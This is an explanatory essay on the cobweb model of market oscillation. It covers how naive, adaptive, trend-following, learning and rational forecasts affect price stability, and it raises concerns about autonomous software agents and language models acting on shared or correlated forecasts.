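# Oscillation and instability when autonomous agents respond to shared forecasts

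## How can acting on a forecast make a market swing?

The cobweb model in economics describes a market in which producers choose how much to make before they know what price they will get. They have to act on price forecasts, which help set the actual price by influencing how much they produce. Some of these markets settle down, while others can swing between high and low prices for years without any outside disturbance. The same reasoning applies to retail pricing software, trading programs, and any other group of decision-makers who respond to a prediction of something that their responses change. Programs add a complication because many of them may use the same forecast.

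### The pig farmer's story

Suppose pork is expensive this spring. A farmer expects the price to stay about the same and decides to raise more pigs. That means keeping young sows for breeding instead of sending them to slaughter, so for now even less pork reaches the market and the price may rise a little further. A sow is pregnant for nearly four months, and the piglets need roughly six more to reach slaughter weight. For most of a year, the farmer sees only the high price, which seems to confirm the decision.

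The other farmers have all seen the same high price and raised more pigs too. The extra pigs come to market together, and the price drops because buyers will take that much pork only if it is cheap. Each farmer then expects low prices to continue and cuts the herd, and selling off the breeding sows adds to the glut. Most of a year later, too few pigs arrive, pork is expensive again, and farmers go back to keeping sows.

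No farmer in this story makes a mistake that would matter alone. One farm's extra litters do not move the price of pork. The trouble is that thousands of farms have drawn the same conclusion from the same number. Nor does the swing need a second outbreak of disease to keep it going. Poitras (2023), in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*, contrasts this kind of explanation with an older one, in which a crop failure or a war disturbs the market and normal conditions return once the disturbance has passed. (The story is a model, and Larson (1967) described a line of criticism that had been sharpening ever since economists took it up.)

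The swing requires a delay between the decision and its outcome, a forecast that guides the decision, and an outcome that depends on everyone's decisions together. Without the delay, farmers would see the glut forming and stop breeding at once. If a contract fixed the price before the sows were bred, farmers would not have to rely on a price forecast that could be wrong. And if the outcome did not depend on their decisions, acting on the forecast would not change it, just as people who carry umbrellas because of a weather forecast do not change the chance of rain.

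*The Cobweb Theorem* (Ezekiel, 1938), a widely cited early summary, sets out much the same conditions. Producers plan as if present prices will continue and as if their own plans will not affect the market; production takes at least one full period to change; and the supply on hand sets the price. Ezekiel knew that real producers do not fully meet these conditions. A farmer can plough under a crop that no longer looks worth harvesting, and the weather may affect the size of the harvest more than the acreage does. The conditions can also hold outside farming, as when students choose a degree by the salaries that graduates earn today and all reach the job market together several years later.

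### Negative and positive feedback

The pork market has negative feedback, meaning that a higher average price forecast leads to a lower price, because farmers who expect high prices produce more. A speculative asset market, such as a market in shares that people buy mainly to resell, has positive feedback. A higher average forecast there raises the price, because investors who expect high prices buy more. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) make the same distinction between commodity and speculative markets in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*.

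Negative feedback, which engineers associate with stability, can cause swings when the correction is delayed. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room at a steady temperature. In a shower with long pipes, however, someone who finds the water cold turns the tap towards hot, feels no change and turns it further. Scalding water then arrives, and they repeat the mistake in the other direction. Each correction is in the right direction but comes too late and is too large. The pig farmer has the same problem over a period of years.

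Positive feedback causes a different problem. If investors expect a share to rise and buy it, their buying pushes the price up and the forecast looks accurate. Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, calls such forecasts almost self-fulfilling. The price can move far from what the asset is worth while forecasters see only small errors, whereas pig farmers find out within the year that they were wrong.

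### What producers expect

Whether a market with negative feedback swings depends a good deal on how producers forecast prices. The farmer in the story has naive expectations and forecasts that the next price will equal the last one. A farmer with adaptive expectations moves the old forecast part of the way towards the last price, so one who expected 100 and saw 140 might now expect 120. Rational expectations are forecasts that equal the model's prediction, given the available information and the way everyone will respond. Economists took up these three kinds of expectations in roughly that order between 1930 and 1961.

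One objection to naive expectations is that they require farmers never to learn. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, Muth (1961) pointed out that in the cobweb model the farmers' forecast and the model's prediction ordinarily lie on opposite sides of the normal price. When farmers expect an unusually high price, the theory predicts an unusually low one, yet they repeat the mistake year after year. Henry Schultz, one of the economists who devised the model, had already conceded the point but did not think such behaviour "extremely improbable". Muth replied that anyone who understood the market better than the farmers could profit by speculating in pork, running a farm, or selling the farmers a price forecasting service. These profits would last until the average forecast matched the theory's prediction.

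Muth's hypothesis describes farmers' average expectation, so it does not require them to solve equations or to agree with one another. One may guess too high and another too low with negligible effect on the market, so long as the errors of different farms are not strongly correlated. Errors cancel when farmers make them separately, but not when every farm subscribes to the forecasting service and the service is wrong.

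### Ways of sharing a forecast

A shared forecast is one that many agents act on at once. The simplest example is a single published number, such as the pork price a farm ministry expects next autumn. Muth mentions a 1958 proposal by the agricultural economists Gerald Dean and Earl Heady for more government forecasting to offset growing instability in hog prices. A good public forecast may be better than many poor private ones, but if it is wrong, everyone who relies on it makes the same error.

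Farms can also use the same supplier's model but get different forecasts, because each enters its own herd, region and feed costs. But if the model overestimates how long high prices last, it does so for every customer. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting one crop variety in every field. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the formal treatment to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. They showed in 2021 that a common scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave the group worse off than noisy, independent judges would.

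Sharing is hardest to notice when separate models are trained on the same data. Farms that buy from rival companies may think they are independent, and the companies may think so too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models from three companies that are now some generations old, on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Spiro primarily suspects overlapping training data, since all such models learn from large portions of the public internet. Similar fine-tuning and similar designs could also contribute, and the study could not separate these causes.

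The 0.77 correlation probably overstates the problem, because part of it comes from the questions being hard. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question will make identical errors, even if they developed the habit independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that how much agreement counts as too much depends on what one thinks independence would look like, and on which models and questions one compares.

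Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found substantial agreement, using a different measure. They compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, looking only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent models would agree more than a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this holds for price forecasts, which neither study tested, a farm that switches to a rival supplier gains less independence than it would expect, and the gain shrinks as the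 models improve.

Forecasts move a market only when somebody acts on them. Spiro looked for signs that Metaculus users had moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and found no shift beyond what the users' general movement towards the truth would explain. But the comparison used forecasts from early 2023 and had little statistical power. Metaculus users were also better forecasters than the models, so they had less reason to defer to them than people with less skill or time do.

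Software agents, meaning programs that set a price or place an order without a person approving each step, can be programmed to follow a forecast, while people have to be persuaded. They also make shared forecasts more likely. A company can sell the same forecasting program to every farm in the country at almost no extra cost per copy, and buyers who compare accuracy will tend to pick the same few products. Copies that receive the same data give much the same forecast.

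Software agents also act on a forecast sooner than people do. Farmers hear the news on different days and some ignore it, which spreads their response over months, whereas programs that watch the same price feed can all respond within the same second. In the pig market, fast software doesn't shorten the ten months of breeding and fattening, but it makes producers start at the same time. Shares and online listings have no such production delay, so a whole cycle can fit into minutes. Speed can also help, since an agent that sees its error early can correct it while it is small.

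### Where the model came from

People noticed the pattern long before they could explain it; Poitras traces one report, about French grain prices, to 1704. The name "cobweb" comes from Kaldor (1934), in *A Classificatory Note on the Determinateness of Equilibrium*, and refers to the web that prices and quantities trace on a supply-and-demand diagram from year to year. The model grew out of a 1925 study of the American potato market, in which the economist Henry Ludwell Moore wanted to draw both a demand curve and a supply curve from one set of yearly figures, for 1900 to 1913. This was difficult because each year had only one price and one crop. Moore paired each crop with the same year's price to get demand, and with the previous year's price to get supply. Lendjel (2000), in *The statistical origin of the cobweb diagram*, shows that Moore barely explained the second pairing and used it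 mainly as a statistical device. Taken literally, though, it means that farmers plant according to last year's price, which is the pig farmer's rule.

Three economists worked out the consequences in 1930, all starting from Moore's work but apparently independently of one another. Schultz, who had been Moore's student, wanted to justify the statistical method and drew a market whose swings die away. Tinbergen (1930), in *Bestimmung und Deutung von Angebotskurven Ein Beispiel*, wanted tools for economic planning and showed both swings that shrink and swings that grow. Umberto Ricci, an Italian with little patience for Moore, worked through an example using Moore's own potato curves. If one crop falls 20% short, the price rises to about 28% above normal, farmers plant for that price, and the next crop is 23% too large. The price then drops to a third below normal, and the following crop is about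 27% short. Ricci called this the "tragic fate of a growing disequilibrium". The American potato market had plainly not behaved this way, and Ricci counted that against Moore's curves. A slightly different supply curve gave swings that stayed the same size or faded out.

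## When does the basic cobweb settle, and when does it oscillate?

In the basic cobweb model, whether swings grow or fade depends only on the slope ratio, g, which is the slope of supply divided by the slope of demand, ignoring signs. This is why Ricci could turn a growing swing in the potato market into a fading one with a small change to the supply curve.

### The slope ratio

Suppose buyers take 200 − p thousand pigs a year when the price is p. Farmers produce 20 thousand, plus 0.8 thousand for each unit of the price they forecast. If they forecast 100, they produce 100 thousand pigs, and buyers take that many at a price of 100. The forecast comes true and nobody has a reason to change plans, so 100 is the equilibrium price.

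If the average forecast is 110 instead, farmers produce 108 thousand pigs, and buyers take the extra 8 thousand only if the price drops to 92. A forecast 10 above equilibrium has led to a price 8 below it. The slope of supply here is 0.8 and the slope of demand is 1, so g is 0.8. The same steps work for any straight supply and demand lines. Raising the forecast by one unit raises output by the slope of supply, and each extra unit of output lowers the price by 1 divided by the slope of demand. Writing "deviation" for the distance above or below equilibrium, this gives

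price deviation = −g × forecast deviation.

Nothing so far depends on how farmers forecast. If they have naive expectations, the forecast is last period's price, and the equation becomes

this period's price deviation = −g × last period's price deviation.

The minus sign puts the price on the opposite side of equilibrium each time, and g decides whether it lands nearer or further away. Starting from a price of 110:

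| g | Successive prices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 110, 92, 106.4, 94.9 | The swings fade |
| 1 | 110, 90, 110, 90 | A lasting two-cycle |
| 1.25 | 110, 87.5, 115.6, 80.5 | The swings grow |

When g is 0.8, a deviation halves about every three periods, and when g is 1.25, it doubles in about the same time. Moore's potato curves, as Poitras reproduces them, have a supply slope of 0.801 and a demand slope of 0.702. The ratio g is therefore about 1.14, which is why Ricci's swings grew. The swings would have faded with any supply slope below 0.702.

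A high g means that producers react strongly to price and buyers hardly react at all. Food markets are often like this, since people do not eat twice as much pork because it is cheap. According to Muth, Dean and Heady blamed the growing instability of hog prices on demand that had become less responsive over the years, which is a rise in g. (On the usual diagram the condition looks backwards. Economists draw price on the vertical axis, so a responsive supply curve looks flat, and the market settles when the supply line is the steeper of the two.)

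Prices can keep swinging even when g is below 1, because each new disturbance, such as a disease or a change in feed costs, starts another fading swing before the last one has died out. With g at 0.8 and unrelated shocks every period, the variance of the price is about 2.8 times what the shocks alone would produce. Alternating prices are therefore not enough to conclude that g is 1 or more.

### Slower updating

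Farmers who correct their forecasts only part of the way can hold a market steady at a much higher g. Nerlove (1958), in *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena*, worked out how much higher. Suppose the last forecast was too high by an amount f, measured from equilibrium. The price then came out g × f below equilibrium, so the farmers see an error of (1 + g) × f. With adaptive expectations they take off a fraction β of that error, the updating weight, which leaves

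new forecast deviation = [1 − β(1 + g)] × old forecast deviation.

The price deviation is always −g times the forecast deviation, so it has the same multiplier. The market settles if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. Any positive β keeps it below 1, so the market settles if β is also less than 2/(1 + g). If β is no more than 1/(1 + g), the multiplier is not negative and the price does not alternate. Setting β to 1 gives naive expectations and the earlier condition that g must be below 1.

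With g at 3 the two limits are 0.5 and 0.25. The price again starts at 110:

| Updating weight β | Multiplier | Successive prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | −3 | 110, 70, 190, −170 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | 110, 86, 119.6, 72.6 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 110, 90, 110, 90 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 110, 94, 103.6, 97.8 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 110, 100, 100, 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 110, 106, 103.6, 102.2 |

A weight of 0.1 closes the gap no faster than 0.4 does. It replaces overshooting with sluggishness, and if the equilibrium itself moved, these farmers would take a long time to follow it. The weight 1/(1 + g) reaches equilibrium in one step, but to choose it a farmer would have to know how strongly every other farmer and buyer responds. (Muth arrived at the same weight as the rational one for a market in which disturbances to supply are permanent.)

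Nerlove took up an argument by the economist Gustav Åkerman, who thought the textbook cobweb exaggerated the swings for a different reason. Farmers who have expanded do not go back to their old supply curve when the price falls, because they have already paid for the barns. Larson (1967), in *The Quiddity of the Cobweb Theorem*, explains that each level of output farmers reach shifts their short-run supply curve, so they stop short of the full reversal that the simple model requires. Forecasts that change slowly and output that adjusts slowly both damp the swings.

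Adaptive expectations do not always damp the oscillations enough to make a market stable. Poitras reports that when Nerlove estimated the model using data from 1909 to 1932, cotton and corn were stable but wheat was not. Nerlove found this "somewhat difficult to believe" and suggested that wheat might be unstable only within a certain price range, with buyers responding more strongly once it became cheap enough.

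### Following a trend

Unlike adaptive forecasters, who lag behind the price, some forecasters project its latest change forward. Richard Goodwin in 1947 and Arnold Collery in 1955 studied producers who forecast the next price by adding a fraction θ of the latest change to the last price. If the price has just risen from 100 to 110 and θ is 0.25, they forecast 112.5.

When g is 0.8, the swings fade under naive forecasts. If forecasters instead extrapolate the latest price change with θ at 0.25, prices run 110, 90, 112, 86, 116.4, and the swings grow. In a cobweb the latest change is always about to reverse, so extending it moves the forecast further in the wrong direction. For positive θ, the market settles only if g is below 1/(1 + 2θ), which is two thirds when θ is 0.25.

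Trend-following does not always destabilize prices, though many economists have treated it as a cause of instability in itself. Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad (2013) show in *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting* that when g is 0.5, producers can add a quarter of the latest price change to their forecasts and prices still converge. Trend-following narrows the range of g over which prices settle, so it prevents convergence only where g was already fairly close to 1. Larson adds that it could undo the damping that Åkerman attributed to shifting supply curves, though he doubts that this matters much in practice.

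A negative θ means that producers expect part of the last price change to reverse, and in a cobweb they are right. The best value is −1/3, which puts two thirds of the weight on the last price and one third on the price before it. This keeps the market stable for any g below 3. Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad found no obvious reason why this split works best. But if producers expect the whole change to reverse, they are in effect using the price from two periods ago as their forecast. The limit on g then falls back to 1, and a full cycle takes four periods instead of two.

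### Longer averages and longer delays

The two-price rule stabilizes the market because highs and lows in a two-cycle cancel in the average, which keeps the forecast near the middle. Averaging more prices helps further. Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad use the logarithms of prices, which turns curves of constant elasticity (the percentage response to a 1% price change) into straight lines, and g becomes the ratio of supply elasticity to demand elasticity. They prove that with a production delay of one period and equal weights on the last n prices, the market settles whenever g is below n. If producers average five years of prices, the market settles even when supply responds nearly five times as strongly as demand.

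If producers simply use the latest price, the length of the production delay has no effect on whether the market settles. Many people in the copper industry, where a new mine takes several years to open, nevertheless think such delays are what makes metal prices swing. With a delay of five years, this year's price determines the price five years from now, next year's price determines the one after that, and so on. The result is five separate, interleaved cobwebs, each of which fades if g is below 1. A longer delay only slows the cycle, which takes twice the delay to complete.

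Delays do matter when producers average. In one example, g is 1.7 and producers average six past prices, with slightly more weight on the recent ones. The market is stable with a delay of two periods, swings at a nearly constant size with three, and is unstable with four. A six-year average smooths out a two-year cycle very well but does little to a cycle lasting decades, because all six prices come from the same high or the same low, so producers respond much as naive ones would.

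When the delay gets very long, the swings grow more slowly per period but by more per round of investment. Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad describe longer delays as having a stabilising effect on unstable markets, because growth per period falls back towards zero. In the same example, the swings grow by 2.8% per period with a delay of 4, 3.8% with a delay of 10, 2.3% with 20 and 1.3% with 40. But a producer makes one round of decisions per delay, and over a full delay those rates multiply the swing by about 1.12, 1.45, 1.58 and 1.68, which approaches the 1.7 of naive forecasting.

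### Why the swings stay bounded

With g at 3, the naive farmers reached a price of −170 in three steps. Even with g at 1.25, the eleventh price after the start would be below zero. Straight supply and demand lines can describe a market only near its equilibrium, and a market with g above 1 does not stay near equilibrium.

Real supply curves are S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Output stops rising at high prices because farms run out of land and barns, and it stops falling at low prices because some farms keep a minimum herd. Near equilibrium, the steep part of the curve gives a g above 1, so prices move away from equilibrium. Further out, supply barely responds to price, so the swings stop growing. Under naive expectations, prices end up in a two-cycle at an intermediate distance from equilibrium.

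In *Learning in Cobweb Experiments*, Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2003) built three markets of this kind, where g near equilibrium was 0.87, 1.96 and 7.75. If every producer is naive and there are no random shocks, prices in the first market settle near 5.6. Prices in the second eventually alternate between about 1.5 and 9.1, and in the third between about 1.2 and 9.2. The final swing is almost the same size in the third market as in the second, although g is about four times as large. Once g is well above 1, it mostly determines how fast prices leave equilibrium, while the flat ends of the supply curve determine how far they go.

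When producers are naive, prices in these markets can't follow any pattern more complicated than a two-cycle. A higher price this period means a lower price next period and a higher one the period after, so every second price moves steadily in one direction toward a limit. Adaptive expectations remove this restriction because the new forecast mixes the old forecast with a price that falls as the old forecast rises. At the flat ends of the supply curve the price hardly responds, so a higher old forecast gives a higher new one. In the steep middle the price response is stronger, and a higher old forecast gives a lower new one. Forecasts that start close together near equilibrium move apart, while forecasts that start far apart can lead to the same new forecast. Repeated stretching and folding of this kind can produce chaos, which is irregular but bounded motion in which tiny initial differences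 grow until prediction fails.

Carl Chiarella argued in 1988 that an S-shaped supply curve and adaptive expectations could make a cobweb stable, cyclical or chaotic. His argument relied on an approximation to the model's equation, and Finkenstädt and Kuhbier (1992), in *Chaotic dynamics in agricultural markets*, objected that it gave no exact proof of when chaos occurs. They instead obtained complicated motion from a straight supply line and a curved demand line. Hommes (1994), in *Dynamics of the cobweb model with adaptive expectations*, then proved that chaos is possible even when supply always rises with price and demand always falls. Adaptive expectations, which are updated more cautiously than naive ones, make the swings smaller but can also make them less regular.

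*The Cobweb, Borrowing and Financial Crises* (Commendatore and Currie, 2005) gives an example with ordinary cost and demand curves and a g of a little over 7 near equilibrium. The market settles when the updating weight is below 0.24, in line with Nerlove's condition. Above that it goes into a two-cycle, then into longer cycles, and between about 0.38 and 0.56 chaotic ranges alternate with regular ones. From 0.71 upwards the two-cycle returns and widens as the weight approaches 1, so the crudest forecasters produce the most regular and most noticeable swings.

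### Would producers go broke?

Norman Buchanan objected in 1939 that a cobweb which keeps swinging would ruin the farmers in it. In the two-cycle between 110 and 90, suppose the price farmers plan for just covers their costs and a normal profit. When they plan for 110, they produce 110 thousand pigs, sell them at 90 and lose 20 on each. When they plan for 90, they produce 90 thousand, sell them at 110 and gain 20 on each. The loss per pig equals the gain, but farmers sell more pigs at a loss, so "losses will inevitably exceed profits". Losses grow if the swings grow, but the total loss has a limit if the swings fade, which is why Larson exempts that case.

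The objection seems to rule out a cobweb whose swings grow forever, although such a market would soon hit a price of zero anyway. The swings could still grow for several rounds while savings last.

The objection is weaker against bounded swings, because it depends on what the supply curve measures. Buchanan's arithmetic assumes that every pig costs as much as the price the farmer planned for. If the curve instead shows the cost of raising one more pig, the earlier pigs cost less, and the farmer earns a surplus on them that pays for the land. In the same two-cycle, with no fixed costs, that surplus averages 4,850 thousand a year, compared with 5,000 thousand in a steady market. Farmers could sustain this 3% loss of surplus indefinitely.

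Larger swings hurt producers more. In Commendatore and Currie's example, average profit falls as the updating weight rises past 0.24 and turns negative at about 0.26. Producers start to borrow at about 0.28, and with unlimited credit, any who borrow will eventually go bankrupt. The chaotic range lies entirely above 0.28. Naive producers who relied on loans would last two periods. Commendatore and Currie therefore criticise earlier work on chaotic cobwebs for never checking whether the producers in the model could stay in business.

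Their own remedy is to limit credit. Producers who can spend only their own money cannot go bankrupt, even with negative average profits, and the price swings continue at about the same size. If banks instead lend up to four times a producer's own capital, prices become more volatile than without loans, but average profits turn positive and bankruptcies are rare. A bad year leaves producers in debt and unable to borrow, so they produce the minimum until they have paid off the debt. The resulting shortage keeps the price high during that time. When banks lend up to ten times a producer's own capital, bankruptcies become more common again.

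## Can agents learn their way out of the cycle?

Producers would not have to survive the swings if they stopped making the forecasting errors that cause them. Economists disagree about whether producers would stop, mainly because they make different assumptions about what producers know, how much past data producers use, and what a better forecast costs.

### A forecast that comes true

Muth looked for the forecast that the market would not prove wrong. If the average forecast is f above equilibrium, the price comes out g × f below it, leaving aside shocks that nobody could have foreseen. The forecast matches the price it leads to only if

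f = −g × f, or (1 + g) × f = 0.

Because g is positive, f has to be zero. The rational forecast is therefore the equilibrium price, and it removes the cycle at any g, even where naive farmers would produce growing swings. A surprise such as a bad harvest still moves the price, but the next forecast stays at 100, so the disturbance lasts one period.

Rational farmers do change their forecast when they see a shock coming. Suppose g is 0.8, as in the earlier pig market, and farmers hear before breeding that a disease will kill 18 thousand pigs. If they didn't change their plans, the price would rise by 18. But farmers breed more pigs when they expect a higher price, so the only forecast that comes true is a rise of 18/(1 + g), or 10. With that forecast, they breed 8 thousand extra pigs, leaving the market 10 thousand short, and the price rises by 10.

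To work this out, a farmer has to know the equilibrium price, the value of g, the size of the shock, and what other farmers will forecast. *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics* (Evans and McGough, 2020) points out that rational expectations are generally rational only if everyone else has them too. If all the other farmers naively expect 110, the price will be 92, and a lone farmer who forecasts 100 will be wrong. *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis* (Guesnerie, 1992) agrees with Muth that every farmer has an interest in forecasting correctly, but objects that this alone does not bring isolated farmers to the same forecast.

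Muth had some evidence that firms do better than the naive rule. In surveys, their average forecasts were more accurate than simple extrapolation, and higher forecasts tended to go with higher prices, whereas the cobweb theory ordinarily predicts the opposite. The forecasts also moved less than prices did. Rational forecasts would too, because they leave out shocks that nobody can foresee, so this pattern does not by itself show bias. The surveys do not show how firms came to forecast this well.

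### Learning from past prices

Farmers who know nothing about supply and demand curves can still use the average of all past prices as their forecast. When they have seen n prices, the newest one counts for 1/n of the average. Averaging is therefore a form of adaptive forecasting in which the updating weight shrinks with each new price, from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4.

The table compares this with a constant updating weight of 0.6 when g is 3. Both groups of farmers have seen a single price of 110 and start by forecasting 110.

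| Round | Forecast (average of all prices) | Resulting price | Forecast (constant weight 0.6) | Resulting price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 70 | 110 | 70 |
| 2 | 90 | 130 | 86 | 142 |
| 3 | 103.3 | 90 | 119.6 | 41.2 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 72.6 | 182.3 |

The constant weight gives the same multiplier as before, −1.4. For the averagers, the nth price multiplies the forecast's distance from equilibrium by 1 − (1 + g)/n, which here is −1, then −1/3, then 0. Their forecast reaches exactly 100 because 1 + g is a whole number. When 1 + g is not a whole number, the forecast approaches 100 without reaching it.

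Averaging eventually brings prices to equilibrium for any positive g, but the swings can get much worse first. With g at 9, the average is 14 times as far from equilibrium after four prices as it was after one, and it starts to move closer only with the sixth. Real prices could not swing that far, so the result describes only where prices end up, and farmers could still face large swings in the early rounds.

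Farmers can also forecast prices by running a regression of past prices on something they can observe in advance, such as feed costs, and running it again whenever a new price arrives. Bray and Savin (1986), in *Rational Expectations Equilibria, Learning, and Model Specification*, proved that in a cobweb with ordinary supply and demand curves, the estimates converge to the rational values with probability one.

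These producers use the wrong statistical model while they are learning. They treat the link between feed costs and prices as fixed, when their own changing forecasts keep altering it. Marcet and Sargent (1989), in *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, call this a "continually falsified assumption" and explain when learning succeeds in spite of it. Suppose farmers believe that an extra unit of feed cost raises the price by b. They act on that belief, which makes the true effect c − g × b, where c is the effect if nobody changed plans. New data pull the estimate towards the true effect, so the pull is

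(c − g × b) − b = c − (1 + g) × b.

This is zero at the rational value, c/(1 + g), negative above it and positive below it, so for any positive g the data move the estimate toward the rational value on average. Farmers can overshoot only by changing their estimate too much at once, and they eventually stop doing so as their record grows. In a market with positive feedback stronger than one for one, the data move the estimate away from the rational value on average, and the probability of convergence is zero.

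The steps must not shrink too fast either, or farmers would stop learning before their forecasts converged. Flam and Kaniovski (1997), in *Price Expectations, Cobwebs and Stability*, require that the updating weights add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as weights of 1/n do. Under that condition they prove convergence for curved supply and demand as well, provided a higher forecast always lowers the average price.

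Agents who learn can also settle on a forecast that is not fully rational. Evans and McGough describe producers whose regression leaves out one of two factors that affect costs. Their estimates converge under the same condition as before, but if the two factors tend to move together, producers attribute part of the omitted factor's effect to the one they track.

A constant updating weight makes sense if the market may be changing, because old prices then become misleading. Evans and McGough give 0.01 to 0.05 as typical weights in models of quarterly economic data. By Nerlove's condition, even a weight of 0.05 would keep a cobweb stable for any g below 39. But farmers with a constant weight never stop reacting to noise. With g at 3 and unrelated shocks every period, the variance of the price is 1.06 times what the shocks alone would cause if the weight is 0.05, and 3.25 times if it is 0.4.

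Averaging has the opposite fault, because it adapts more slowly to change as past data accumulate. If demand shifts permanently after 40 periods, averagers in the same market need 8 more periods to get halfway to the new equilibrium, compared with about 75 if the shift comes after 400.

### Reasoning without a price record

Guesnerie asked whether farmers could find the equilibrium by reasoning alone, which he calls "eductive" reasoning. His farmers sit in separate rooms and have no past prices to learn from. Each farmer knows the supply and demand curves and knows that all farmers are rational. These facts are also common knowledge, meaning that all farmers know them, know that all farmers know them, and so on without end.

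In the earlier pig market, buyers take 200 − p thousand pigs, farmers supply 20 thousand plus 0.8 thousand per unit of the forecast price, and g is 0.8. Each farmer can reason as follows:

1. Nobody buys pigs at more than 200, so the price cannot be higher than that.
2. No farmer will plan for more than 200, so output cannot exceed 180 thousand and the price cannot fall below 20.
3. No farmer will plan for less than 20, so output is at least 36 thousand and the price is at most 164.
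4. No farmer will plan for more than 164, so output is at most 151.2 thousand and the price is at least 48.8.

The limits 200, 20, 164 and 48.8 are the prices that naive farmers would produce over four seasons if they started from 200. Here the farmers work through the cobweb by reasoning, before they breed any pigs. Each limit is a fifth closer to the equilibrium price of 100 than the one before, and eventually 100 is the only price left.

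If g is 1.25 and the equilibrium is still 100, farmers can't rule out any price from 0 to 200 by this reasoning. Farmers planning for a price of 200 would produce more pigs than buyers would take even for free, so the price could be as low as 0. Farmers planning for a price of 0 would produce nothing, so it could be as high as 200. Guesnerie proved that in the straight-line market, reasoning leads to equilibrium if g is below 1 but not if it is above 1.

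The reason becomes clearer if a farmer has to justify a forecast of 150. With g at 1.25, the forecast makes sense if the other farmers expect 60. They might expect 60 if they think everyone else expects 132, which would make sense if those people think everyone else expects 74.4. Each belief is less extreme than the one before, so the farmer never has to assume that anyone believes something absurd. With g at 0.8, the chain of beliefs is 150, 37.5, 178, 2.3, 222. It ends with people expecting a price that no buyer would pay, so a rational farmer has to give up the forecast of 150.

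Guesnerie's condition is as strict as the one for naive farmers. He shows that reasoning leads to equilibrium from a given price ceiling if and only if adaptive learning would too, with every constant updating weight up to 1. Farmers who learn adaptively with a small weight can therefore reach equilibrium in a market where perfect reasoners could not agree on a price.

Common knowledge is also a demanding assumption, even when g is below 1. With g at 0.8, about twenty steps of "they know that we know" are needed to bring the limit within 1 of equilibrium. With g at 0.3, three steps bring it within 3. The test is therefore more believable for markets where g is well below 1 than for those where it is just under 1.

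The problem is easier when agents can see what others have done. In Guesnerie's model, half the farmers plant first and the other half plant after seeing how much the first group planted, as with winter and spring wheat. If everyone starts by expecting the price to fall within a reasonably narrow range, reasoning succeeds for any g below 2, because the second group can offset some of the first group's mistakes. He conjectured that with more groups planting in turn, the upper limit on g would rise to the number of groups.

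Long planning horizons make it harder for agents to reason their way to equilibrium. In *Eductive Stability in Real Business Cycle Models*, Evans, Guesnerie and McGough (2014) tested whether reasoning leads to equilibrium in a standard model of a whole economy, where people's decisions depend on their expectations for the distant future as well as the next period. It never did, because decisions were too sensitive to those expectations.

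### When accurate forecasts cost money

Muth expected competition to reward good forecasters. *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (1979) objects that competition will drive out "irrational" producers only if rational forecasts are not too costly or difficult to make. If rational forecasts cost more than they earn, producers who skip them do better.

Brock and Hommes (1997), in *A Rational Route to Randomness*, built this choice into the cobweb. Each period, a producer can pay for a perfectly accurate forecast or use the last price for free. Let n be the share of producers who pay. The accurate forecast already allows for the mistakes of the naive producers, and the price deviation works out as

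new price deviation = −[g(1 − n)/(1 + g × n)] × last price deviation.

The model is the ordinary naive cobweb if nobody pays for the accurate forecast, and the price returns to equilibrium at once if everybody does. When only some producers pay, they partly offset the naive forecasters. With g at 2.7, the swings fade if more than about 31% of producers pay.

Producers choose by comparing last period's profits. A naive forecast is wrong by the latest price change, and the profit lost by producing the wrong amount grows with the square of that error. The gain from an accurate forecast is therefore half the slope of supply times the squared price change. The share who pay next period is

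n = 1/(1 + e^(−v × (gain − cost))),

where v is the switching speed. At a v of zero, producers ignore profits and split evenly. At a very high v, nearly all of them choose whichever forecast has just earned more.

The table follows one market in which g is 2.7, the supply slope is 1.35, a forecast costs 1, and v is 5. Hommes (2005) uses the same values for an example of chaos in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*.

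| Period | Price deviation | Gain from an accurate forecast | Share who pay next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | −0.26 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 12% |
| 4 | −1.22 | 2.44 | over 99% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.7% |

At first, prices are calm and an accurate forecast isn't worth buying, so nearly all producers forecast naively. The price swings grow until naive producers lose more than the forecast would have cost. Almost all of them then buy it, and their accurate forecasts bring the price back to within about 0.0004 of equilibrium, where the forecast is again not worth buying. The remaining deviation grows about 2.6-fold per period, and the swings return about eight periods later.

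Faster switching makes this market less stable, even though producers respond more sharply to profits. At switching speeds (v) below about 0.77, the price holds steady because enough producers keep paying for the accurate forecast in calm periods, when it isn't worth the money. Above that, a two-cycle appears, and at higher speeds the swings become irregular. Brock and Hommes proved that chaos occurs over a substantial range of speeds whenever g is above 1 and the accurate forecast costs anything. If that forecast is free, at least half of producers use it and the market always settles.

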